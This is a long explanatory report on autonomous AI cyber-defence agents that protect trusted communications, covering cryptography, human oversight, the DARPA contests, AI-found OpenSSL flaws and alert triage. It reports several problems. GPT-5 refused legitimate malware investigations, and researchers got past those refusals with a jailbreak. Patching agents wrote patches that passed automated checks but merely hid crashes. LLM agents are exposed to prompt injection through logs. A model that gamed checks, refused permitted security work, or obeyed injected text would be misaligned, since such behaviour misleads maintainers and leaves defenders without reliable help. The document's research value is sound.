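# AI agents that defend trusted communications: what they do and the risks of letting them act alone

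## What trusted communication requires and what a cyber-defence agent is

A cyber-defence agent is software that watches a network or a device, chooses defensive actions and carries them out, sometimes without waiting for a person's approval. Armed forces, companies and public bodies want such agents because malicious software can do damage faster than people can react. They want to protect, among other things, trusted communication, which is an exchange of information in which the parties can rely on confidentiality, integrity, authenticity and availability. Cryptography secures much of this while a message is in transit, but it gives little protection against an attacker who already controls the sender's or the receiver's device. A good part of an agent's work is dealing with such attackers.

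### One message between two offices

Suppose a head office sends its depot an instruction to release a consignment of medicine to a named driver on Thursday. Confidentiality means that no outsider can read the instruction, so a thief can't learn the cargo or the day from it. Integrity means that the depot receives the text as head office sent it, with the same driver's name. Authenticity means that the instruction really came from head office. *Recommendation for Key Management*, a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines availability as "timely, reliable access to information by authorized entities". An instruction that reaches the depot on Friday doesn't meet this requirement, even if it is secret and genuine.

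These properties depend on one another. In their guide for writers of internet standards, *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, Rescorla and Korver (2003) point out that secrecy is of little use to a sender who is exchanging secrets with the attacker. Integrity has the same weakness, because a message can arrive unaltered and still come from an impostor.

The two offices get most of what they need from cryptographic keys. A key is a value needed to perform, reverse or check a cryptographic operation. With symmetric cryptography, both offices share one secret key. With public-key cryptography, each office has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which it can give to anyone. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one.

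To keep the instruction confidential, head office can generate a new symmetric key, encrypt the text with it, and then encrypt that key with the depot's public key. Only the depot's private key can recover the symmetric key needed to read the text. However, this doesn't prove who sent the instruction, because anyone may hold the depot's public key.

A digital signature lets the depot check that the order came from head office and was not changed on the way. Head office computes the signature from the text and its own private key, and the depot checks it with head office's public key. The check fails if even one character has changed. A valid signature also gives the depot evidence to show a third party if head office later denies sending the order. It does not hide the text, and by itself it does not show that the message is new. Rescorla and Korver describe an attacker who records a protected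 request for a share trade and, without reading it, sends it again so that the trade goes through twice. Unless the depot checks dates or serial numbers, the same kind of attack could make it hand over two consignments.

The depot also needs to know whose public key it has. It can check this with a certificate, a file that contains the key and its owner's name and is signed by a certification authority that both offices trust. The chain of certificates usually starts with one that the authority has signed for itself. NIST notes that such a signature protects the certificate's contents but does not establish who made it, so trust in the certificate depends on how securely the offices obtained their copy. If somebody steals head office's private key, the authority can revoke head office's certificate, which warns others to stop relying on the key.

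Standards for secure email combine these tools. *Secure/Multipurpose Internet Mail Extensions (S/MIME) Version 4.0 Message Specification* (Schaad, Ramsdell and Turner, 2019) uses signatures for authentication, integrity and proof of origin, and encryption for confidentiality. It does not list availability. An attacker who cannot read the instruction can still delete it in transit or flood the depot's mail server until no mail gets through. The guarantees also depend on algorithms that may weaken over time. A draft revision announced in NIST's *Comment on Recommendation for Key Management* (2025) adds algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers.

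### When an attacker controls one end

All of this assumes that the two communicating devices are themselves sound. Rescorla and Korver make this assumption explicit, while granting the attacker nearly complete control of the channel between the devices. They call protection without that assumption "extraordinarily difficult".

Malicious software on the head office computer can read the instruction before encryption. It can also replace the driver's name before head office signs, and the signature will be valid for the false text. If it can use the private key, it can issue its own orders, and the certificate will match them. At the depot, similar software can read the message after decryption or change what appears on the screen. The depot could then hand the medicine to the wrong person even though every cryptographic check passes. Arkko and Farrell (2021), in *RFC 3552 additions due to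 evolving Internet thread model*, a proposed update to the 2003 guide, argued that designers often need to protect users against compromised or malicious endpoints as well.

Recent attacks on messaging apps follow this route. In November 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned of spyware aimed at users of Signal and WhatsApp. According to the security company Bitdefender, the attackers target the phone rather than the end-to-end encryption. SecurityWeek lists cases that include exploits requiring no action from the victim. Other attackers persuade the victim to scan a QR code that links the account to the attacker's device. Privacy Guides' *State-sponsored spyware campaign targeting Signal and WhatsApp, CISA warns* (2025) describes such codes on phishing pages that imitated applications used by the Ukrainian military. Once the device is linked, the encryption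 still works as designed, but the attacker is now one of the intended recipients. FBI and CISA's *Russian Intelligence Services Target Commercial Messaging Application Accounts* (2026) similarly reports that Russian intelligence compromised individual accounts without breaking the encryption or the applications.

Better encryption would not have helped these victims. Someone, or something, had to notice the unfamiliar linked device and remove it.

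### The agent's working cycle

*Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019) is the revised version of a design from a NATO research group. It defines an agent as software that perceives its environment and acts purposefully on it, and on itself, to achieve its goals. The agent works in a cycle, which an agent on the head office mail server can illustrate.

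The agent begins by sensing, which means collecting information such as a log entry showing that the logistics manager's account has begun to forward copies of its mail to an outside address. *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018), the report of a NATO workshop, sorts the possible inputs into network traffic, event logs, hardware readings, operating system traces, and higher-level information such as the goals of the current mission.

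The agent then has to judge the state of the system from incomplete and partly wrong data. The forwarding may be theft, or the manager may have gone on holiday and set it up for a colleague.

A plan is a series of actions meant to bring about a better state, and it can include branches and time limits. Here the agent might look up which device created the forwarding rule, suspend the rule if the device is unfamiliar, and lock the account if the rule comes back within the hour. Acting means carrying out the plan and checking its effects, including unwanted ones. Finally, the agent may learn from the outcome to improve later judgements, either while operating or in separate training sessions.

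Conventional alarm systems make a judgement and leave the response to people. An agent also acts on its judgement, so a mistaken judgement can lead to a mistaken action. If the manager really was on holiday, the agent has produced a false positive (legitimate activity judged to be an attack) and may then act against an innocent employee, even if it plans and carries out its response without error.

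### Four kinds of agent

Agents differ in how they get from evidence to action. Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues (2026), in *COHORT*, distinguish four kinds.

A scripted agent follows a fixed sequence of actions without reasoning as it runs. For example, it might quarantine any file that matches a known piece of malware. People can read the script in advance and know what the agent will do, so this kind is the easiest to approve. But it responds only to situations its programmers foresaw.

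A planning agent keeps a model of the network and works out a sequence of actions that would take the network from its present state to a desired one, so it can devise a response that nobody wrote in advance. Its plans depend on how accurate the model is. If the model omits the depot's dependence on a server, the agent will produce plans that cut the depot off.

Reinforcement learning (RL) agents learn by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward, usually in a simulated network. They can discover tactics that no programmer would have thought of, but people find the trained policies hard to inspect. Frydman and colleagues add that such policies transfer poorly from one environment to another. An agent that defends a simulated office well may do badly in a real one with different machines.

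Large language model (LLM) agents use a language model to interpret evidence, plan and call software tools. Their general knowledge from training lets them handle an unfamiliar log format or a new kind of attack report, and they can explain a proposed action in plain words. Frydman and colleagues count both as advantages over agents that rely on RL alone. But language models also hallucinate. They can invent a threat or miss a real one, and a fluent explanation may make the error harder to spot. Attackers can also plant text in an email or a log entry so that the model treats it as an instruction, which is known as prompt injection.

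Real systems mix these kinds. An LLM may investigate an alert and then start a scripted response, and some research prototypes pair an LLM with an RL policy. The person who has to approve an agent benefits from knowing which part of it selects the action.

### Degrees of human involvement

Three terms describe how people are involved in an agent's actions. With a human in the loop, a person approves each action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the agent acts while a person watches and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, nobody is involved while the agent acts.

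These labels fit single actions better than whole agents. The mail server agent might search logs with nobody involved. It might suspend a suspicious forwarding rule for ten minutes while an analyst in the security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors the organisation's networks, watches and can restore it. It would have to ask for approval before revoking head office's signing certificate, because the depot should then reject every genuine instruction from head office until head office has a new certificate.

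*Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, guidance from Australia's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, recommends such a division, with human approval for "high impact or state-changing actions" and autonomy only for actions that are narrow, preapproved and reversible. Taken literally, the two rules conflict, because even a ten-minute block, which is reversible, changes the state of a network. An organisation that adopts them has to write down which actions need approval and which the agent may take alone.

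An agent's degree of autonomy can also change with circumstances. The NATO design provides for human control when communications allow it and for independent action when they do not. Supervision from on the loop works only if the person has time to intervene, and an analyst watching an agent cannot stop an irreversible step that takes half a second.

### From the Cyber Grand Challenge to language models

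The first large public trial of autonomous cyber defence was the final of the Cyber Grand Challenge, which the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. Seven machines played Capture the Flag, a contest in which each side defends its own software while probing its opponents'. They had seconds to find and patch flaws in custom-made programs that nobody had analysed before, according to DARPA's *"Mayhem" Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016). The archive in MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge* records 96 rounds in a little over nine hours, or less than six minutes a round. The rules forbade any manual input.

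Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh team ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize, and DARPA (2016) confirmed the result after an audit. Mike Walker, who ran the programme, called the event proof of principle for defence at machine speed and compared it to the Wright brothers' first flight. The comparison is fair, because the machines worked in a purpose-built testbed and repaired software, which is different from finding an intruder in a working network.

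NATO's research group IST-152, which also began in 2016, set out to design an agent to fight enemy malware inside military vehicles and vessels. The group assumed that the malware would get in and that links to human experts might be down. In the 2019 version of the design, Kott and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, no agent yet had all the required abilities.

Researchers then built simulators to train candidate agents, starting with CyberBattleSim and CybORG and later adding PrimAITE. CybORG is the basis of a series of public contests called the CAGE Challenges. A simulator represents a network as a set of abstract states, so an RL agent can repeat the same intrusion many times using few resources. The drawback for communication is that a simulator treats blocking a machine as a single change of state and omits the side effects of a real firewall command.

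SOCs have since adopted agents built on language models, mainly to sort alerts, explain threats and suggest remedies. Frydman and colleagues found that most of this work keeps a human in the loop. The Australian Signals Directorate gives an illustrative scenario, without measurements, in which a SOC platform correlates data from across an organisation and presents the most urgent incidents to analysts.

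Research prototypes go further. In COHORT, one LLM agent proposes a defence, another turns it into commands for firewalls, switches and routers, and a third criticises the result. The system then replays the original attack on an emulated network, a replica that runs real device software. Of the defences it generated, 46.7% both hindered the attack and left the network connected, compared with 10.7% for a single agent with the same model and tools. These criteria were lenient, since any reduction in the attack's progress counted and the connectivity check was only one test on the local network and one web request. The attacks followed a script and did not adapt. People still had to put any defence into a live network.

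### Access and speed

Even so, more than half of COHORT's defences failed, because they did nothing against the attack, broke a connection, or both. The machines of 2016 also had trouble keeping services available. According to a remark quoted by Gizmodo, most of them found most of the bugs, but "if a team stumbled on availability, they basically never recovered". Kott and colleagues accept that their agent may "break" the computer it defends, disable important software or corrupt data, and they weigh that risk against the harm the enemy would do if the agent did not act.

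To be useful, an agent needs access to logs, accounts and firewalls, and permission to use it before a person has read the alert. That access and permission also make the agent dangerous. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that excessive access, untrusted inputs and automated actions without safeguards can open new paths of attack. An agent that can revoke head office's certificate within a second of a theft can do so just as quickly after a false alarm, leaving the depot with no instruction it can trust. Anyone who gains control of the agent can also revoke the certificate deliberately.

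## Finding and repairing flaws in communication software

Most programs that encrypt messages use a shared library rather than their own encryption code. The best known is OpenSSL, which is free and open-source. It handles keys, certificates and signatures, and sets up connections under Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects websites and much email in transit. In *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days*, the security company AISLE cites industry estimates that OpenSSL encrypts at least two thirds of internet traffic.

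A flaw in such a library affects every program that uses the faulty part. In June 2026, OpenSSL (2026) fixed one that could make the library accept forged messages in the format underlying S/MIME email. If the depot had relied on the flawed function to detect tampering, it could have accepted a forged order even though nobody had stolen a key and every certificate was valid. The same release fixed a more serious flaw in a function that verifies signatures. That flaw affected seven version lines. Neither flaw affected BoringSSL, Google's offshoot of OpenSSL, because its developers had deleted the affected code when they split from the original project, according to BoringSSL's *OpenSSL Advisory* (2026).

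Mail servers and VPN gateways concentrate risk. A VPN gateway, for example, decrypts the traffic of a whole office and must be reachable from the internet. An attacker who exploits one flaw in it can reach every channel that passes through it, even if the users at both ends protect their keys.

### From a suspicion to an installed repair

An agent that looks for flaws in communication software follows much the same steps as a human researcher. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes these steps in detail for seven systems that competed in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge.

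The agent first maps either a whole code base or only the latest change. It indexes the functions and their connections, and looks for the places where outside data comes in. This can be a large job. For example, Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, has about 4.9 million lines of code. People decide beforehand which software the agent may examine and what it can reach. *Frontier AI* (2026), from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), recommends a sandboxed test environment and an account with only the permissions that the work needs. It also warns that a hosted AI service may send an organisation's source code to the vendor. Britain's NCSC wants organisations to ask first what they hope to achieve and whether AI is the best way to do it, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*.

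Next the agent proposes possible flaws. Some of the contest systems combined a language model's reading of the code with conventional scanners and lists of functions that programmers often misuse. These proposals are unconfirmed leads, even when the agent's explanation is plausible. In a trial described in the UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, one team passed each lead through six agents in turn, each challenging the previous agent's work. The agents downgraded one finding after they found a backup mechanism in place. A team member then checked every line.

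To confirm a flaw, the agent needs a test that others can repeat. In the contest, this test was an input that made the program crash or otherwise behave abnormally. An older technique, fuzzing, finds such inputs by feeding a program huge numbers of altered files or messages. Zhang and colleagues ran a standard fuzzer on the contest's planted flaws and found 30 of 40 in C programs, but only 4 of 23 in Java programs, where the input often had to be a valid document. The contest systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed. Zhang and colleagues credit most of this gain to language models, which can work out from the code what a valid input looks like.

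One flaw caused a crash only on the second run of a test, so systems that ran their test once discarded a valid proof. A crash shows that a defect exists, but not that an attacker could exploit it. Some flaws don't cause a crash, such as when a library accepts a forged message. A test for such a flaw has to specify the correct behaviour, which is to reject the message, and a person who knows the protocol should confirm that specification.

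The agent then looks for the cause and writes a patch. In August 2026 OpenSSL repaired a flaw that could corrupt memory when an operation on an encrypted message failed. The new code reserves enough space for the worst case, so the failed operation can no longer write past the end of that space. This removes the cause, which a patch that merely caught the crash would have left in place. Three of the contest systems also wrote patches without a confirming test, for flaws that were easy to see but hard to trigger. They limited the number of these patches and submitted them late, because they lost points for wrong ones.

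Testing a patch usually means checking that the program still builds, that the input that exposed the flaw no longer triggers it, and that the project's own tests still pass. Two contest systems also fuzzed the patched program for a few minutes, and three asked a language model to judge the repair. These checks can catch a bad patch, but none can show that a patch is correct, because tests cover only the behaviour somebody thought to test.

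At the handover, the project's human maintainers normally decide whether the report describes a real vulnerability, how serious it is and which repair to adopt. There is good reason to leave these decisions to people. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 100 papers and concludes that researchers have built agents that can act, but not yet agents with limited authority or auditable behaviour.

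People can take weeks to repair a flaw after it is reported. Thai Duong of the company Calif.io, working with Anthropic and its language model Claude, reported the flaw in OpenSSL's signature function on 27 April 2026. Igor Ustinov wrote the fix. OpenSSL announced a security release on 2 June and published it on 9 June, six weeks after the report.

Even then, the fixes protected only those who installed them. The developers of FreeBSD, an operating system that includes OpenSSL, had to issue their own update. On 10 June the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *OpenSSL security advisory (AV26-572)* (2026) urged administrators to apply the fixes. Administrators normally choose when to update a working mail server, and careful ones update a few machines before the rest. For the two oldest affected versions, OpenSSL supplies fixes only to customers who pay for premium support.

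### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 as a successor to the Cyber Grand Challenge. The organisers used real open-source projects instead of custom-made programs. They planted new flaws in many of these projects, which included curl (a tool and library for transferring data), Wireshark and OpenSSL. In the August 2025 final, seven systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language-model credit. A patch earned three to six points and a test confirming a flaw earned one or two, because a patch saves developers more work.

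According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% at the semifinal a year earlier. DARPA first gave the number of planted flaws as 70, so some accounts quote lower percentages. Teams submitted a patch in 45 minutes on average. They also found 18 real, unplanted flaws, one of which maintainers discovered and patched in parallel, and supplied 11 patches for real flaws. Zhang and colleagues, who had access to the competition's database, count 25 real flaws and 12 patched.

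DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per task, but a single repaired flaw could count as several tasks. In DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a successful task is a confirming test, a patch, an assessment of a bug report or a bundle linking such results. The teams spent $359,000 in all, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 planted and real flaws they patched. This figure overstates what one system would cost, since the seven teams often repaired the same flaw, but it leaves out the time people would need to review the patches.

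The high success rate partly reflects the choice of flaws. Zhang and colleagues found that a single standard technique could solve about half of the flaws under laboratory conditions, and that a system that reliably applied such techniques would have finished in the top three. The winner, Team Atlanta, scored nearly 80% more than the runner-up, mainly because its software kept running after the second- and third-placed systems had stopped. OpenSSL was a harder target because the organisers had planted no flaws in the version that counted for points, so only real flaws could score there. Zhang and colleagues record real flaws in ten projects, but not in OpenSSL.

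DARPA then offered another $1.4 million for finding and fixing flaws in important software outside the contest. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and had earned $830,000, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Operators of critical infrastructure have been slower to adopt the tools. Theori, which came third in the contest, had signed agreements with fewer than five operators.

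### OpenSSL's flaws in 2026

AISLE began examining OpenSSL with its own AI system in the same month as the final. On 27 January 2026, the OpenSSL project fixed 12 flaws, all of which AISLE had reported. Some dated from 1998, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Autonomous System Uncovers Long-Standing OpenSSL Flaws*, so expert reviewers had missed them for more than two decades. Ten of the 12 flaws were low risk, according to heise online's *OpenSSL*, though attackers could use them to knock services offline.

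On its website, AISLE quotes Tomas Mraz, chief technology officer of the OpenSSL Foundation, as saying that AISLE disclosed all 12 issues and that its reports were of high quality. His statement confirms that the flaws were real and that AISLE reported them, but not how much of the work the software did alone. AISLE calls the discovery autonomous but says its researchers contributed patches in several cases. Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026) endorses the work and quotes the company's claim of credit for 13 of the 14 OpenSSL flaws that received 2025 identifiers.

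OpenSSL's own records are better evidence on later cases, although they mostly name people rather than AI systems. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* credits two AISLE researchers and Alex Gaynor of Anthropic with finding and fixing a low-severity flaw from April 2026. The record of the June flaw in the signature function gives a severity of High and credits a researcher working with Claude. This is the clearest maintainer-published case of AI helping to find a serious flaw in the library.

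AISLE also says that OpenSSL's maintainers now run its tool on proposed changes before accepting them. It says this kept several vulnerabilities out of releases in 2025. People outside the project can't easily check that, because there is no public record of flaws fixed before release. If it is true, this is the most valuable use of the technology for communication software, because a flaw caught at that stage needs no emergency update.

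Different researchers are also finding the same flaws. In the April case, researchers at two companies found the same flaw. Bhabani Sankar Das reported another, a memory flaw that OpenSSL fixed in August, on 18 June, and Filipe Casal of the security company Trail of Bits independently reported it on 29 June. Whether or not they used AI, their reports came eleven days apart. An attacker could have found the flaw too, and the fix was still about two months away.

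### Reports that cost more than they find

A language model can write a convincing but worthless vulnerability report in seconds, and a maintainer has to read it to find out that it is worthless. In January 2026 the curl project stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports. According to the blog HackingPassion, curl had received 20 reports in three weeks, and none described a real vulnerability.

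By April, curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, was writing in *High-Quality Chaos* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026) that worthless AI reports were no longer a problem. Between 15 and 16% of reports described confirmed vulnerabilities, slightly more than in 2024, and many more of the rest than before pointed to ordinary bugs. But reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, which was already more than double that of earlier years. The maintainers still had to read about six reports to find each vulnerability, and they had more vulnerabilities to fix.

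In the British government trial, too, agents produced possible findings far faster than people could check them. Teams from nine organisations scanned public government code for a month and produced 407 findings for £13,000 in model fees, not including the cost of the staff who did the checking. Some findings concerned weaknesses that the organisations already knew about and had contained. The organisations fixed all the critical findings. The teams concluded that filtering out weak findings early mattered more than finding many.

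### Patches that pass their tests and are still wrong

Zhang and colleagues examined how often bad patches pass automatic checks. They gave two patching agents the planted flaws and inputs that triggered them. The agents were Claude Code, a general coding tool, and a simple agent built for security repairs, both using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Two reviewers then read every patch that passed all the automatic checks. They rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 (38%) and 26 of the other agent's 57 (46%). The model fees came to about $341, and the manual review took two person-weeks.

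Some of the rejected patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause. For example, an agent would limit how many times an endless loop could repeat instead of correcting the loop. Other patches changed what the program did. In shadowsocks, a tool that encrypts network traffic, one patch made part of the text-encoding code unreachable. In Wireshark, agents confused the length stated in a packet, which an attacker controls, with the length the program has verified. A similar mistake in signature-checking code could be much worse, because an agent could stop a crash by skipping the check, and the depot would then accept an unsigned order without any error message.

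The contest systems varied widely in how accurate their patches were. About 84% of Team Atlanta's patches were correct, compared with only 23% of those from the team All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain. Shellphish had no incorrect patches, which Zhang and colleagues attribute partly to strict filtering and partly to the flaws it happened to patch. The more accurate systems tended to test patches against several inputs that triggered the flaw, fuzz the patched code, or have a model review it. Current models may well do better than those of 2025. Even so, a maintainer can't tell from a passed test which patches are wrong, and that is reason enough to have an expert read every patch to encryption code.

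### More patches than people can install

On 1 May 2026 Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave". He expects AI to expose flaws that have built up over decades in all kinds of software, and suppliers to respond with a rush of updates. Early figures support this forecast. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox after using Claude Mythos, compared with 22 found by an earlier Claude model, according to a security executive quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK's NCSC warns of ‘wave of patches’*. RUSI's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* reports that Mozilla had not disclosed how severe the 271 were.

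In the spring, Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had kept their strongest models from the public while software companies used them to repair products. This may not have given defenders much extra time. In iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*, the Australian Signals Directorate cited research showing that cheap models anyone can download find many of the same flaws as Mythos. The agency concluded that defenders can no longer assume attackers will be many months behind.

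The British advice is mainly about which systems to update first. An organisation that cannot update everything should start with systems exposed to the internet, such as mail servers and VPN gateways, and work inwards, with critical security systems next. It should turn on automatic updates, especially "hot" patches that install without interrupting service, and install updates sooner if they fix flaws attackers are already exploiting. SQ Magazine reports that the agency also wants organisations to install updates by default, including on embedded devices.

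Updating by default is risky because a bad patch will then spread as fast as a good one. This most affects operators of critical infrastructure, who often run customised equipment on which they struggle to test patches or cannot install them at all. Andrew Carney, who ran the AI Cyber Challenge for DARPA, told Cybersecurity Dive that his conversations with these operators are mostly about the new tools' ability to validate a repair. For an ordinary mail server on the internet, updating quickly is the better choice, because attackers can learn from the published fix where the flaw was.

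In its guidance of 18 June, New Zealand's NCSC gives more attention to organisations that search their own code. It says that before they start searching, they should have a process for filtering out false positives and ranking the remaining findings. It also tells them to fix whole classes of flaw rather than single instances. Because attackers will exploit some flaws before a patch exists, it tells organisations to assume that attackers will get in and to watch their networks for suspicious behaviour.

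Some systems will never receive a patch. If the depot's mail server runs one of the two oldest OpenSSL versions and nobody pays for support, it will not get the June fixes, however quickly an agent found the flaws. The British agency advises bringing such a system back into support or replacing it. Until then, the New Zealand guidance suggests asking whether it needs to be accessible from the internet.

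## Watching traffic and investigating alerts

Patching leaves gaps, so an organisation also has to look for intruders who are already inside its network. Sensors and detection rules raise alerts. In what security operations centre (SOC) staff call triage, somebody investigates each alert and either closes it or escalates it to a more experienced analyst. Escalating a harmless event wastes the analyst's time, but closing an alert about a real attack is usually worse because nobody may look at it again.

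### From a log entry to a verdict

Suppose head office gives its managers personal certificates, which they use instead of passwords to log in to the mail server. At 02:14 on Wednesday, the server records a login with the logistics manager's certificate. The log entry contains the time, the certificate's serial number, a network address and a device identifier. A rule checks the device identifier against the list of registered laptops, finds no match and raises an alert.

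Since the login needs the matching private key, either the manager has moved that key to another device or somebody else is using it.

An agent starts by adding facts missing from the log entry, a step analysts call enrichment. The staff directory shows that the manager is allowed to sign release orders to the depot, so a stolen key would be serious. The network address belongs to a mobile phone company. The list of registered laptops is five days old, so it could be missing a new one.

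The agent then searches other logs for related events, a step called correlation. It usually does this through a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which gathers logs from the whole organisation and makes them searchable. It finds that the manager's registered laptop was connected to the office network at 02:14 as well. Three minutes after the login, somebody set up a rule that forwards the manager's mail to an outside address.

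The agent then lists possible explanations and works out what else should be true if each were correct. If the IT department had replaced the laptop, there should be a ticket and normally a new certificate, because a private key should not be copied between machines. If a thief had copied the key, the old laptop's log might show which program read it. The agent finds no ticket, but that doesn't rule out a replacement, since a technician may have filed it under a colleague's name. It then searches the old laptop's log and finds that an unknown program exported the key on Monday.

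The agent now recommends escalation. It cites the exported key, the two devices online at once and the forwarding rule, and says it doesn't know how the program reached the laptop. An analyst can check those records in a few minutes. The agent may lock the account in the meantime only if people have given it that authority.

### What a language model adds

The rule that raised this alert is an example of what Axelsson calls policy detection, in which people decide in advance which behaviour is undesirable (*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, 1999). Such a rule is easy to run and understand, but it raises an alert for every unregistered laptop, including harmless ones. Anomaly detection instead treats whatever is unusual for a user or computer as suspect. A statistical model that had learned the manager's working hours could have flagged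 the login without a rule about devices, but it would also flag the first night the manager worked late.

More elaborate systems link related events into chains. But as Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, a fixed procedure still determines what these systems examine. An LLM agent can choose its next search based on the last result. It can also read a technician's note about a broken hinge and a borrowed laptop, and explain its verdict to an analyst.

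The agent is exposed to prompt injection through the logs it reads. It is also much slower and more expensive than a rule, so it makes sense to run it on alerts rather than on all traffic.

Attackers who use AI agents may make both older methods less effective. In a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) expect such attackers to vary their tactics, stay below the thresholds of anomaly detectors and blend in with the legitimate AI tools on a network. They also expect simultaneous attacks on many targets to strain triage, and they call for AI companies to develop and test triage tools with defenders.

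### Why most alerts are false

A detector that catches 99% of attacks can still raise alerts that are about 99% false if attacks are rare. In a hypothetical network, 10 of the 1,000,000 sessions each day are malicious. The detector catches 99% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It therefore raises an average of 9.9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones a day, so its precision, the share of alerts that concern a real attack, is just under 1%.

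The cause is the base rate, meaning how common attacks are among all sessions. Harmless sessions outnumber malicious ones by about 100,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate among them produces more alerts than all the attacks together. Catching every attack would barely change the precision. Reducing the false-positive rate changes it a great deal:

| False-positive rate | False alerts a day | Precision |
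|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 91% |

Axelsson made this argument with Bayes' theorem. If I stands for an intrusion and A for an alarm, then

P(I|A) = P(I) × P(A|I) / [P(I) × P(A|I) + P(not I) × P(A|not I)]

The left side is the precision, the share of alarms that are genuine. P(A|I) is the detection rate and P(A|not I) is the false-positive rate. He imagined a site with a few tens of workstations that produced 1,000,000 audit records a day and had two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so P(I) was 20 in 1,000,000. With perfect detection and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, about 66% of alarms would be genuine. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, the figure would be 58%. At 100 false alarms a day, against two real intrusions at most, precision would fall to about 2%. He thought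 nobody would then care when the alarm went off.

Axelsson admitted that his input probabilities were subjective, but the argument depends only on attacks being rare, not on the exact values. He also expected the problem to grow, because faster computers would produce more records while intrusions probably wouldn't increase as quickly.

Some reported figures look much better than 1%. *CORTEX* (2025), which presents a triage system made of several LLM agents, cites industry reports, including one from Orca Security, that put false positives at 40 to 45% of alerts. Such figures depend on what people count as false. The rule in the example correctly spotted an unregistered laptop, so analysts might disagree about whether the alert was false if the laptop turned out to be harmless.

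An investigation raises precision by adding independent evidence. Suppose the agent in this example checks each user's registered laptop for signs that somebody copied a key, and finds them in 90% of real attacks and 1% of innocent cases. About 9 of the 10 true alerts and 10 of the 1,000 false ones remain after this check. Precision rises from 1% to about 47%, but the system misses roughly one more attack a day.

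This calculation works only if the new evidence can be wrong for different reasons than the old evidence. A replacement laptop may bring a new device identifier, network address and mail program version, and an agent that treats these as three separate warnings counts one innocent event three times. The exported key and the forwarding rule are better evidence because a new laptop explains neither. *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a benchmark for detecting malicious insiders, cites a study in which agents that compared email, server and network-address activity produced substantially fewer false positives than systems that relied on one source.

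### Judging evidence that somebody else has found

Recent models judge alerts well when researchers give them the relevant evidence. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues at Concordia University and Canada's defence research agency tested four models on 135 alerts from two public collections of network traffic. OpenAI's GPT-5 did best, judging 98 of 100 alerts correctly in one collection and 34 of 35 in the other. The much smaller GPT-4o-mini got 75 and 18 right. Each model missed one of the five attacks in the smaller collection.

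GPT-5 raised no false alarms on the 80 harmless alerts, but a system that wrongly escalates almost 4% of harmless alerts would still have about a one in twenty chance of getting all 80 right. To show with the same confidence that a detector meets the rate of 1 in 100,000 from the illustration, researchers would need to test it on about 300,000 harmless cases without a single error.

The models did less well at reconstructing a whole attack. Jajodia and colleagues tested 11 models on 229 questions about 25 incidents, such as which address had scanned the network and which file had carried the malware. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the best of them, answered about 82% of the questions in an average incident but got every answer right in only 8 incidents. Early mistakes led to wrong answers later. For instance, an agent that fails to extract a malicious PDF from recorded traffic cannot determine what the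 PDF did.

GPT-5 also stopped some investigations with policy errors. The researchers got it through all the incidents by using a jailbreak, a prompt that bypasses a model's safety rules. A SOC should not have to depend on a jailbreak, so it needs to find out before an emergency whether its model will refuse to examine malware.

### Finding the evidence

Real triage is harder because the agent has to decide what to look for. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025) tested agents on questions that required searching 57 tables of security logs. The best model earned a reward of 0.606, which left much room for improvement.

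Tsegai and colleagues tested the triage decision. They replayed four days of recorded logs through a working SIEM system and gave agents 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of them from a staged attack. Each agent started with one alert and searched for the rest. All the agents used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, and the researchers compared five common ways of organising its work.

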